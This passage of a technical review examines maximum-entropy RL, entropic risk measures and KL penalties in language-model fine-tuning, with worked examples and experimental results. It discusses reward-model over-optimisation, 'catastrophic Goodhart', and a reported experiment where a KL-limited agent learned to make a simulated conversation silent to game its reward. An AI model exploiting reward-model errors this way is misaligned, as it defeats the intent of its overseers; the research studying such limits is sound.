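| (1/T) log r | 46% |
| (1/T) log r plus next-state entropy | 63% |

The entropy bonus on actions is the same in all three rows. Changing from r to log r moves the agent towards the safe route, and the next-state entropy moves it back towards the risky route, which has two possible results. Eysenbach and Levine include the next-state entropy because they expect an adversary to find it harder to exploit an agent where the dynamics are random. If the environment is equally random everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can ignore it, which leaves the logarithm as the only difference from ordinary MaxEnt training.

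This caution also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 100 to every reward changes nothing for an ordinary MaxEnt agent if episodes have a fixed length. The safe route now gives a reward of 104 and the risky one 101 or 109. The logarithm is nearly a straight line over this range, so an agent trained on log r now prefers the risky route, which has the higher average.

Eysenbach and Levine list two main limitations. Their robust set differs from those in other work on robust control, such as all dynamics within a given KL divergence of the original, and MaxEnt RL may not be robust over those sets. The pessimistic reward is also hard to compute when the randomness of the transitions varies between states, because the designer has to estimate their entropy. They add that MaxEnt RL may not be the best way to obtain robust policies.

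An example in the paper shows how unusual the robust set can be. The next state is a number with normally distributed noise, and an adversary shifts its mean. Eysenbach and Levine point out that the adversary must also increase the variance to stay within any finite budget. The calculation integrates the ratio p/p̃ over an infinite line, so even unchanged dynamics would exceed the budget. Restricting the calculation to a bounded range of states avoids this, but the size of the budget then depends on that range.

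### Why an entropy bonus cannot equal a worst case over dynamics

Ashlag and colleagues prove that no better choice of robust set could turn the lower bound for dynamics into an exact result like the one for rewards. Let Ω(π,P) be any regulariser that depends on the policy π and the original transition probabilities P, but not on the reward. Unless Ω is always zero, there is no set of alternative dynamics for which, whatever the reward function,

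worst-case return over the set = return under P + Ω(π,P)

The proof uses a reward that is the same constant for every state and action. The agent then earns the same return under any dynamics, so the worst-case return equals the original return and Ω(π,P) must be zero. Since Ω does not depend on the reward, it must be zero for every other reward function as well.

Suppose an agent in a one-step problem always takes the first of two actions, and both give a reward of 5. With α = 1 and a uniform reference, its KL-regularised objective is 5 − log 2, or about 4.31. An adversary that controls the rewards can push the agent's return arbitrarily close to 4.31 by lowering the first action's reward and raising the second's, but one that controls only the dynamics cannot push it below 5.

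The theorem applies to policy entropy, the entropy of visited states, and KL penalties with a fixed reference policy. It does not rule out lower bounds. Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound for state entropy, which also requires positive rewards and uses the average of log r. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature gives a weaker bound over the same set of dynamics. However, they do not claim that either bound is tight, and policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

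An exact result is possible if the regulariser can depend on the values of states. Moving a probability of 0.1 from one next state to another changes the expected value by a tenth of the difference between their values, so the damage from altered dynamics depends on how much those values differ. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) derive a regulariser from the set of environments that the designer is worried about. As *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains, this regulariser depends on both the policy and the value function, hence "twice regularized". Derman and colleagues aimed to reduce the computation that robust methods need, whereas the work on MaxEnt RL examines the robustness that an existing method already provides.

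### Two adversaries compared

The entropic certainty equivalent also has the property that the constant-reward proof requires. When every outcome has the same return, it equals the mean for any θ. For negative θ, its formula leads directly to a guarantee about changed odds. If P is the distribution of returns in training and M is the distribution after the odds change, then

E_M[G] ≥ (certainty equivalent under P) − KL(M‖P)/|θ|

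This guarantee uses the original rewards rather than their logarithms. It comes from the imaginary adversary who changes the probabilities of outcomes, whereas the adversary behind MaxEnt RL changes the rewards.

| | Reward adversary (MaxEnt RL) | Opponent who alters chance (entropic risk, θ < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| What it alters | the reward for each action in each state | the probabilities of the possible next states |
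| What limits it | with ε = 0, it can lower some rewards only if it raises others | a penalty of 1/\|θ\| per nat of KL divergence, and it cannot make impossible outcomes possible |
| What it sees | the probability of each action, but not which action the agent will draw | the state and the action that the agent has taken |
| What the agent does in response | spreads its choices so that no single action is an easy target | prefers actions whose possible outcomes are not much worse than their average |
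| When it can do nothing | the agent has only one action | every action has only one possible outcome |

Ashlag and colleagues describe the reward adversary for policy entropy as having only local information, because its changes to the rewards in a state depend on the agent's action probabilities there. The adversary for state entropy also has information about how often the agent visits each state, so it can target the ones visited most.

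They also distinguish robust RL, which addresses the possibility that the designer's model of the environment is wrong, from risk-averse RL, which addresses the chance that remains even when the model is right. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble with the same mean, the MaxEnt agent chooses each with equal probability, so the reward adversary cannot lower its return, whatever the stakes. The opponent who alters the odds, however, lowers the gamble's value further as the stakes rise. MaxEnt RL can therefore have an exact robustness guarantee for rewards and still, as the theorem on CVaR showed, accept a gamble with terrible outcomes.

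## Do maximum-entropy policies withstand disturbances in experiments?

Maximum-entropy policies often withstand disturbances, but the benefit depends on the disturbance, and on some tasks the entropy bonus keeps the agent from learning good control. In simulations, agents trained with an entropy bonus coped better than ordinary agents with new obstacles, displaced objects and noisy sensors. These tests mostly measured average performance in a changed environment rather than how bad the worst episodes were.

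### Obstacles, displaced objects and altered masses

Eysenbach and Levine trained two agents to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm, then added three small blocks across the direct route for testing. The MaxEnt agent used soft actor-critic (SAC) with a temperature of 0.01. The other used the same code with a temperature of 0.00001, which made it almost an ordinary agent. Over 100 test episodes, the ordinary agent almost always hit the blocks because it always pushed the puck along the same route. The MaxEnt agent had learned many routes and often avoided the blocks.

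The position of the obstacle matters in a test like this. Suppose two routes are equally good, and an ordinary agent always takes the left one while a MaxEnt agent takes each half of the time. The ordinary agent always fails if an obstacle blocks the left route and always succeeds if it blocks the right, while the MaxEnt agent succeeds half of the time in either case. Randomising therefore raises the success rate for the worst obstacle position from 0% to 50%, which is the kind of robustness that the theorems describe. It does not raise the average over both positions. It also does not protect the worst episodes, since the worst 5% are failures for the MaxEnt agent wherever the obstacle is.

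Eysenbach and Levine came closer to testing a true worst case in a task where the agent had to insert a peg into a hole. For each policy, they used a search algorithm to find the shift in the hole's position that reduced its performance the most. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the MaxEnt agent still solved the task, and at larger shifts neither did.

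In another version of the pushing task, the researchers moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Agents with different temperatures all did well when nothing disturbed the puck, but only the one with the highest temperature coped with large displacements. What counts as a high temperature depends on the task's rewards. A temperature of 0.01 was enough in the first pushing test, while the MaxEnt agent used a temperature of 10 in a test where the arm had to press a button that appeared to have moved.

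Eysenbach and Levine also changed the masses of three simulated walking and running robots, and compared SAC with two methods that train the agent against an adversary to make it robust. They averaged performance over 30 episodes and repeated the training five times. With a high temperature, SAC did at least as well as the specialised methods. Because those methods build on an older algorithm than SAC, Eysenbach and Levine also tried giving them larger networks, a second value network or more exploration. These changes mostly made little difference, but on a one-legged hopping robot, one of the specialised methods with larger networks performed best at high masses.

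MaxEnt training has a different effect from adding random noise to an ordinary policy. In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start, the MaxEnt agent acted predictably while passing them and more randomly afterwards. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle later in the route. An ordinary agent with added noise could also get around the obstacle, but the noise sent it into the penalized regions.

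These experiments do not directly test the lower bound for changed dynamics. That bound requires training on the logarithm of the reward, but the descriptions of the experiments refer to the tasks' usual rewards. In a separate test of reward robustness on four simulated control tasks, Eysenbach and Levine scored policies on the worst-case reward from their theorem. The average of this reward is the MaxEnt objective with α = 1, so the MaxEnt agent was trained to maximise almost the same objective that the test measured, and it did better, as expected.

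A smaller experiment used ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five possible reward functions fixed in advance. Eysenbach and Levine's approximate method for finding a suitable training reward, mentioned earlier, achieved on average 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. Choosing arms uniformly at random achieved 60%, and a policy based on the lowest possible reward for each arm achieved 56%.

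### Scattered obstacles and blocked routes

Randomness in individual actions helps most when a small detour is enough. Ashlag and colleagues compared agents trained with no regularisation, with policy entropy, and with state entropy, which rewards visiting a wide range of states. The state-entropy agents also had some policy entropy to keep training stable. For each kind of regularisation, the researchers chose the largest weight that lowered performance in the original environment by less than 5%. They trained each type of agent 25 times and tested each policy for 200 episodes.

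The first environment was an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward only for reaching the opposite corner. After training in an empty grid, the agents faced three changes:

- **Scattered obstacles.** With seven blocked squares in random positions, the unregularised agent did poorly. Both kinds of entropy helped, and policy entropy had a slight advantage.
- **A long wall.** With a wall in a random column, the state-entropy agent did much better than both of the others.
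- **A moved goal.** With the goal in a random square, policy entropy improved on no regularisation, and state entropy improved the success rate further, particularly when the new goal was far from the old one.

Ashlag and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents randomise. Policy entropy tends to produce small variations around one main route, which can get the agent past a single blocked square but not a long wall. State entropy encourages the agent to use several different routes.

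Ashlag and colleagues found the same advantage for state entropy in the puck-pushing task with blocks between the puck and the goal. Policy entropy gave much less protection than in Eysenbach and Levine's version of the test. Ashlag and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, put the blocks in a different place and limited the entropy weight with their 5% rule. Any of these differences could explain the weaker result, so the two studies do not establish how well policy entropy protects against a blocked route in general.

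In a follow-up experiment, Ashlag and colleagues separated the two kinds of entropy by taking an agent trained with both and training it for two million more steps with state entropy alone. Its actions became much less random, but the agent remained about as robust as before. This suggests that the range of places the puck visited mattered more for robustness than how random each action was.

The program has to estimate state entropy from several episodes, which is a practical drawback. If it used only one, the agent could score well by always taking the longest route to the goal, which visits many states but is completely predictable. In the puck-pushing task, the advantage over policy entropy was no longer clear when each estimate used four episodes. Performance without the obstacle hardly changed, so a designer who tested only in the original environment would miss the problem. Raising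 the weight on state entropy improved robustness at first, but the gains then levelled off.

All of these results are success rates. The experiments did not test the same paper's theorem that entropy can make CVaR arbitrarily worse.

### Noisy observations

More entropy does not always make a policy more robust. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained agents to control two simulated chaotic systems: the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable patterns such as flame fronts. They trained ten agents at each of five levels of entropy bonus, including zero, and added random noise to the observations only during testing.

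They measured the increase in cost caused by the noise as a fraction of the cost without noise. In the Lorenz system, this fraction tended to fall as the entropy bonus rose. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, it fell until the bonus reached a certain level and then rose, particularly at the highest bonus.

A relative measure can make an agent look robust because it performs poorly even without noise. If noise raises one agent's cost from 100 to 120 and another's from 200 to 220, the second appears twice as robust, even though both costs rise by 20 and the first agent's cost is lower with or without noise. The study plotted how the relative increase varied across starting states, which is more informative than a single average, but it did not report a tail measure such as CVaR.

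The entropy bonus in this study also shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, after which every agent had the same ordinary objective. The robustness theorems for the MaxEnt objective therefore do not explain the result. The early bonus seems to have affected which policy the agent eventually learned.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for the cause in the policy networks. They measured the size of the weights in each layer and multiplied these sizes together, which gives an upper limit on how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. This limit followed the same pattern as the noise results: with more entropy, it tended to fall in the Lorenz system, and it fell and then rose in the other system. A network that responds less sharply to its input should also respond less to noise, so the explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation.

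### When the entropy bonus gets in the way

An agent also has to perform well without disturbances, and the entropy bonus can worsen that performance. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that they ran without an entropy bonus. They began with the earlier example of the good and bad states.

The exact MaxEnt policy goes to the bad state about 57% of the time, but SAC did so in almost every episode. One reason is that SAC's Gaussian policy could not match the exact policy in the later states. This lowered the soft value of heading for the good state from −0.60 to −1.70, but lowered that of heading for the bad state only from −0.30 to −0.49. The resulting gap alone would make the agent choose the bad state about 77% of the time, so the Gaussian policy at the starting state, or the training process, must have added to the error. PPO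 learned to go to the good state.

Zhang and colleagues call their general construction, described earlier, an *entropic bifurcation extension*. If the actions that continue the task and those that end it cover ranges of widths w₁ and w₂ and have Q-values Q₁ and Q₂, the soft value of an inserted state is

V = α log(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α))

An ordinary agent always picks a continuing action if ending the episode is worse, so the width of the range of continuing actions doesn't matter to it. For a MaxEnt agent, a narrow range lowers the value of the state. Suppose half of the agent's actions lead towards an original state worth 1 and half towards one worth 0. The range of continuing actions has a width of 0.1 before the better state and 1.9 before the worse one. In both cases, the penalty for ending the episode is so large that the actions that end it contribute negligibly to the soft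 value. An ordinary agent still heads for the better state, but with α = 1 and no discounting, the soft values are 1 + log 0.1 = −1.30 and log 1.9 = 0.64, so the MaxEnt agent heads for the worse state about 87% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues argue that realistic control tasks can have the same structure, with only a few good actions at critical moments. They tested this on three simulated machines, training each algorithm five times:

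- **Vehicle.** The agent steers and controls the throttle of a car that has to follow a curved track at high speed.
- **Quadrotor.** The agent sets the speeds of four rotors to follow a path after a small initial disturbance.
- **Quadruped.** The agent controls eight joints of a walking robot based on a commercial design.

SAC did worse than PPO on all three. SAC learned quickly on a simplified quadrotor where it controlled only thrust and pitch. When it had to control all four rotors, it always failed, while PPO succeeded.

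To examine the cause, Zhang and colleagues trained a second value network on SAC's own experience, but without the entropy bonus. In one situation where the car was about to leave the track, the soft values were highest for an action that took it further off course, because the agent could act more randomly in the states that followed. The values without entropy were highest for a small range of actions that braked and steered back, as PPO did. SAC had collected enough experience to identify a better action, but its objective led it to choose a different one.

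SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so a comparison between them would by itself be weak evidence about entropy. Zhang and colleagues therefore also modified SAC to use the values without entropy wherever these differed greatly from the soft values. This version improved on ordinary SAC in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks and corrected most of its mistakes at critical moments. They present it as a test of their explanation, not a practical algorithm, because the two sets of values are hard to compare when there are many possible actions. A common version of SAC that adjusts one temperature for all states helped on some of the difficult tasks but still did not outperform PPO.

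The entropy bonus helped on three other tasks, where SAC outperformed PPO: balancing a two-link arm, making a one-legged robot hop and getting around a wall that blocked the direct path to a goal. In the wall task, PPO ended up staying in front of the wall, while entropy led SAC to try actions that eventually took it around. This benefit to exploration during training is separate from robustness to changes after training, which none of these comparisons was designed to measure.

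### Agents that optimise entropic risk

*Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* compares entropy regularisation directly with entropic risk. The researchers trained agents on one distribution of conditions and tested them on others, using a grid world that represents problems such as managing inventory or dispatching vehicles. For the comparison, they switched off the entropy bonus in the risk-averse agent and gave risk-neutral SAC agents different amounts of entropy regularisation. A third approach altered the training data.

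The risk-averse agent was more robust than ordinary SAC and performed just as well under the training conditions. Entropy regularisation made agents even more robust but lowered their performance under the training conditions. When the researchers combined the two scores in a weighted average, the risk-averse agent scored higher than the entropy-regularised one if performance under the training conditions had a weight of at least 37%. For a single pair of agents, a break-even point of 37% would mean that the entropy-regularised agent gains about 0.59 points under changed conditions for every point it loses under the training conditions.

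Changing the training data also worked well, but the paper describes this method as less widely applicable. The learning rule for the risk-averse agent relies on an approximation that is accurate when the discount factor is close to 1.

This comparison shows that the two methods make different trade-offs, so a designer cannot replace one with the other and expect the same behaviour. It does not support the idea that entropic risk is always more robust to changed conditions. The 37% figure is based on performance in each set of conditions, not on the worst episodes within them.

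Other tests of entropic risk mostly compare risk-averse agents with risk-neutral ones. The same paper reviews experiments by Noorani and colleagues on two standard balancing and swing-up tasks, cart-pole and Acrobot. Their risk-sensitive actor-critic algorithm outperformed its risk-neutral counterpart when the pole lengths changed after training. An earlier risk-sensitive algorithm did better even when nothing changed. A risk-neutral agent that had found the best policy for its objective would have had at least as high an average return in the original environment as the risk-sensitive agent. Any advantage in average return there must therefore come from how the algorithms learn, which could also explain part of the advantage with altered poles.

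Ito and Kashima's pendulum experiment, described earlier, provides more direct evidence about bad outcomes because it shows the distribution of costs across episodes. All the agents had an entropy bonus, but the risk-neutral agent still had a cluster of high-cost episodes. Adding risk aversion appeared to help, though the evidence is limited.

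## What does the KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning protect against?

The KL penalty limits how far fine-tuning can raise the probability of behaviour that the original model rarely shows. It does not train the model to avoid risk from random outcomes or from errors in the reward, and the penalty can fail when some of those errors are very large.

### The objective and its Bayesian reading

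Developers first train a language model to predict text. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they then ask people which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict the answers, and fine-tune the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. For a prompt x, the objective is KL-regularised RL with a whole response y as the action:

E_π[r(x,y)] − α KL(π‖π0)

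Here r is the reward model's score and the reference policy π0 is usually the model as it was before this last step. The best policy and its score are

π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x), with score α log Z(x)

where Z(x) = E_π0[exp(r(x,y)/α)].

Suppose the original model gives three responses with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. With a KL penalty weight of α = 1, the best policy has probabilities of 67%, 18% and 15%. With α = 0.5, the third response rises to 72%. Without a penalty, the model would give the third response every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this *distribution collapse* and points out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, because variety itself adds nothing to expected reward.

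Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalised objective as a Bayesian update. The original model is the prior, exp(r/α) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π\* is the posterior. The objective equals α log Z(x) − α KL(π‖π\*), so maximising it brings the model as close as possible to the posterior. This explains why the tuned model keeps much of the original's variety. The update does not protect against a bad reward model, because it treats the scores as correct. Korbak and colleagues note that reward models are imperfect proxies whose errors language models can learn to exploit.

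### Why the best score looks like a risk measure

Once a token is chosen, adding it to the text involves no chance, so this is the deterministic case described earlier. The score α log Z(x) is therefore the entropic certainty equivalent of the original model's reward at θ = 1/α. In the example with α = 1, this score is 0.30, above the original model's average reward of 0.12, because the tuned model can choose better responses more often.

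The tuned model is still risk-neutral about randomness it does not control. Suppose it can write one of two programs. The first always scores 0.6, and the second scores 1 or 0 with equal probability because its test is unreliable. Only the average scores, 0.6 and 0.5, enter the objective, so fine-tuning shifts probability towards the first program at every penalty weight α.

The KL penalty also does not make fine-tuning averse to uncertainty about the reward model. The objective is linear in the reward, so if a designer is unsure which of several reward functions is right and averages the objective over them, the result is the objective for the average reward. Suppose one response has a reward of 2 under every candidate, and another has a reward of 12 under half of them and −8 under the rest. Both average 2, so fine-tuning multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, although a risk-averse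 designer would prefer the first.

### How likely can a rare act become?

The penalty does provide a guarantee about costs, including costs that the reward model ignores. For any cost C and any λ above 0, the variational formula gives

E_π[C] ≤ (1/λ) (log E_π0[exp(λC)] + KL(π‖π0))

The first part, (1/λ) log E_π0[exp(λC)], is the entropic risk of the original model, which is the value that a risk-averse agent with θ = −λ would assign to its costs. The second part accounts for how far the tuned model has moved from the original. Entropic risk is therefore used to check the original model, and the tuned model's objective is unchanged. Since the bound holds for every λ, a designer can use whichever λ makes it lowest.

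Let C be 1 if the model commits a particular dangerous act and 0 otherwise. If the original model commits it once in a million responses and the KL divergence is at most 5 nats, the best choice of λ is about 13.5. The original model's entropic risk is then 0.04 and the allowance is 0.37, so the tuned model commits the act at most 41% of the time. Some policy reaches this limit exactly, so the KL divergence alone cannot give a better guarantee. The table gives the highest possible probability for other cases.

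| Probability under the original model | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% | 52% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the act were a thousand times rarer in the original model, a KL divergence of 5 nats would still allow the fine-tuned model to do it up to 27% of the time, down from 41%. The penalty completely rules out only acts that have zero probability under the original model, and language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability.

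These limits apply to any policy within the budget. A policy that maximises the penalised objective satisfies a stronger limit if all rewards lie between 0 and R: no response can become more than exp(R/α) times as probable as it was before fine-tuning. With R = 1 and α = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so the probability of the one-in-a-million act can rise to at most 2.2%. The policy's KL divergence could be as high as 6.7 nats, and a budget of that size on its own would allow the act a probability of 53%. The stronger limit is guaranteed only if training finds the best policy, and real training is only approximate.

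*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes bounded rewards. Some of its analysis also assumes that policies within a given KL divergence of the reference raise no response's probability by more than a constant factor. In the 5-nat example, this constant must be at least 410,000 if any response has a probability of one in a million under the reference.

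For a cost that varies continuously, the bound depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. If costs under the original model follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the lowest bound is

E_π[C] ≤ μ + σ √(2 KL(π‖π0))

so 5 nats can raise the average cost by at most 3.2 standard deviations. The same calculation with reward in place of cost may explain a pattern that Korbak and colleagues list as an open problem for their Bayesian reading. In earlier RLHF experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If the original model's rewards are normally distributed, the best policy at each α produces exactly this relationship.

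### When the reward model's errors are very large

The exponential average in the bound is infinite for every λ when the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−λt) as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the RLHF reward model's score, the proxy reward U, into true utility V and an error X. It proves that if U is heavy-tailed under the original model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average U and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

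The construction makes extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the error exceeds some high threshold and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The last column uses the square-root bound, assuming that true utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

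| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average error | Highest possible gain in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | about 15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.03 | about 1,500 | 0.26 |

A higher threshold gives each success a larger reward, so the policy can reach the same average reward with fewer successes. The KL penalty per success grows only with the logarithm of how rare successes were under the original model, so the total penalty shrinks towards zero. Average utility then returns to that of the original model, because utility is light-tailed and a policy this close to the original cannot change its average by much. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

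Raising α does not help, because the normalising factor Z(x), an exponential average of the proxy reward, is infinite at every α. The formula for the best policy therefore no longer works. The penalised objective has no maximum, because a policy can always increase the proxy reward by more than it increases the KL penalty.

If utility V and error X are independent, and the exponential averages of both are finite at every α, the penalty works much better. The factor exp(U/α) is then exp(V/α) times exp(X/α), so the best policy favours high utility just as it would with a perfect reward model. Suppose both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for utility and 3 for error. With α = 1, the average proxy reward rises by 10, of which 9 is error and 1 is utility. This takes 5 nats of KL divergence, while a perfect reward model would achieve the same gain in utility with 0.5. The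 error accounts for the other 4.5 nats but does not reduce utility.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility has no upper limit, average utility then grows without limit as α goes to zero. Their theorem assumes only light tails, which is slightly too weak. An exponentially distributed error is light-tailed under their definition, but Z(x) becomes infinite once α falls to the error's mean, and no best policy exists below that point.

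Independence is the less realistic condition. In one of their examples, utility has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right except when utility is between −1 and 1, where it makes large errors that average zero. Selecting for very high scores then mostly selects responses from this middle range, so utility cannot grow without limit even though the reward model is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed. (The paper gives 0 as the limit of average utility, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

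### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text were close to a normal distribution. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

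Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and its probability under Llama was about exp(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a policy can gain a large average reward with only a small KL divergence.

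The evidence is reassuring about these two models, but it measures the tails of the whole score, not of the error, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also expect some future rewards to be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would rule out the infinite case, but a trading agent would then receive the same reward for every loss beyond that range, however large.

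Light tails do not prevent ordinary over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true utility falls. Gao and colleagues observed this in 2022, using a larger reward model to stand in for true utility. Kwa and colleagues suggest that over-optimisation happens because error and utility are not independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, an explicit KL penalty produced a higher proxy reward than early stopping at the same KL divergence, but no higher true reward.

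### A reference that only imitates trusted people

A guarantee relative to the original model is only as good as that model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an original model that has learned to imitate people the designer trusts. If these people would never commit some act, but the model commits it once in a million responses, a KL budget of 5 nats still allows the fine-tuned model to commit it in up to 41% of responses. Any finite budget measured against the people themselves would rule the act out, because the KL divergence would be infinite.

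"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" argues that a careful imitator has to give some probability to acts that the people it imitates would never take. Its theorem uses an ideal Bayesian learner that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. One explanation is that the people will behave as they always have, and another is that they will do so only until some unprecedented event, then pursue maximum reward. Both fit the data equally well until the event occurs, so the learner cannot rule out the second. If the second explanation's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first. An RL agent can wait for the event and then follow the second explanation, which adds a total of about 14 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it continues to act that way.

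More training data helps very little. It makes new events harder to describe, which lengthens the program. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem concerns a learner that no computer can run, and it matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same mechanism in a real model.

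In one experiment, the language model Mixtral 8x7B provided the reference policy for an agent playing a teacher, and also wrote the student's lines. The agent earned more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. Each 256-token conversation had a fixed KL budget. With 20 nats, the agent learned to use much of the budget early to make both sides say nothing, because an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it managed this only partly.

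With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can make a behaviour certain if the reference model shows it once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent that often, so the agent had probably moved further from real conversations than from the reference model, which imitated them. GPT-3.5 rated the untuned model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

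They also tested longer conversations with the same total KL budget, which lowers the average KL divergence per token. With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent as before, and with 20 nats they were more frequent. Developers should therefore look at the total divergence. An average of 0.01 nats per token sounds negligible but adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy rather than replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. A limit on total variation distance would let an agent commit an act 1% of the time even if the reference never did. Their new reference is a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations assigns it. It asks for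 help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is in the set, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. Nobody can compute the ideal version, and Cohen and colleagues describe a practical approximation as an open problem.

Penalising divergence from several models at once is easier but gives less protection. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that a weighted sum of KL penalties is equivalent to a single penalty whose reference is the weighted geometric mean of the models, rescaled to sum to 1. If one model gives an act a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, equal weights produce a reference probability of about one in a billion. With a KL divergence of at most 5 nats, the upper limit on the act's probability falls from 41% with the first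 model alone to 27% with the combined reference. The limit reaches zero only if at least one of the models gives the act zero probability.

### Training that makes a model risk-seeking

Some newer methods do change the attitude to risk. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiang, Huang and colleagues maximise

(1/θ) log E_π[exp(θ r(x,y))]

for each prompt, with θ above zero. (They write β for θ.) This resembles the best score under a KL penalty, but here the average runs over the responses of the model in training, while Z(x) averages over those of the original model. The difference matters when a reward is random. At θ = 4, the program with the unreliable test is worth 0.83, more than the 0.6 of the reliable one, so this objective reverses the preference that every KL-regularised model has.

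Jiang and colleagues use the objective to encourage exploration on mathematics problems, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. They modify GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to a prompt and compares each one with the group's average. Their version multiplies the learning signal for response y by

(1/θ) (exp(θ r(x,y)) / average of exp(θ r) − 1)

Suppose 1 of 16 answers to a hard problem is right, and 15 of 16 answers to an easy problem are right. Under a risk-neutral objective, the two problems influence the update equally. At θ = 2, the hard problem has five times as much influence as the easy one, so the model learns more from rare successes and less from rare failures.

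With a reliable checker, changing θ does not change which policy is best for a single problem, because always giving the right answer is best at any θ, but it does change how the model learns. In a test with 100 actions and fixed rewards, Jiang and colleagues started the policy near an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, and training with θ of 4 or more found the best action. They also prove that beyond some point, raising θ slows progress towards the best action.

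The main experiments used five language models and six sets of mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on one of three datasets, pass@1 rose from 26.6% with GRPO to 28.6% with risk-seeking training, and pass@32 rose from 45.3% to 48.3%. Two competing methods had a higher pass@32 but a lower pass@1. More problems went from always solved under GRPO to unreliably solved under risk-seeking training than the other way round, although this affected only about 3% of all problems. For two of the five models, risk-seeking training did no better than the untuned model when there were many attempts.

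*CurveRL* (2026) places several training methods for reasoning on a scale of risk preference and argues that no point on the scale is best for every purpose. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) extends the approach to language models that generate text by gradually filling in a masked response, and lets the risk adjustment depend on how far the response has progressed.

The reason to seek risk is clearer in scientific discovery, where one excellent result can be worth more than many good ones. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a single open problem and keep only its best solution. Their objective also takes the logarithm of an exponential average of reward, which makes training favour solutions with exceptional rewards. They add a separate KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, so one update contains both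 parameters.

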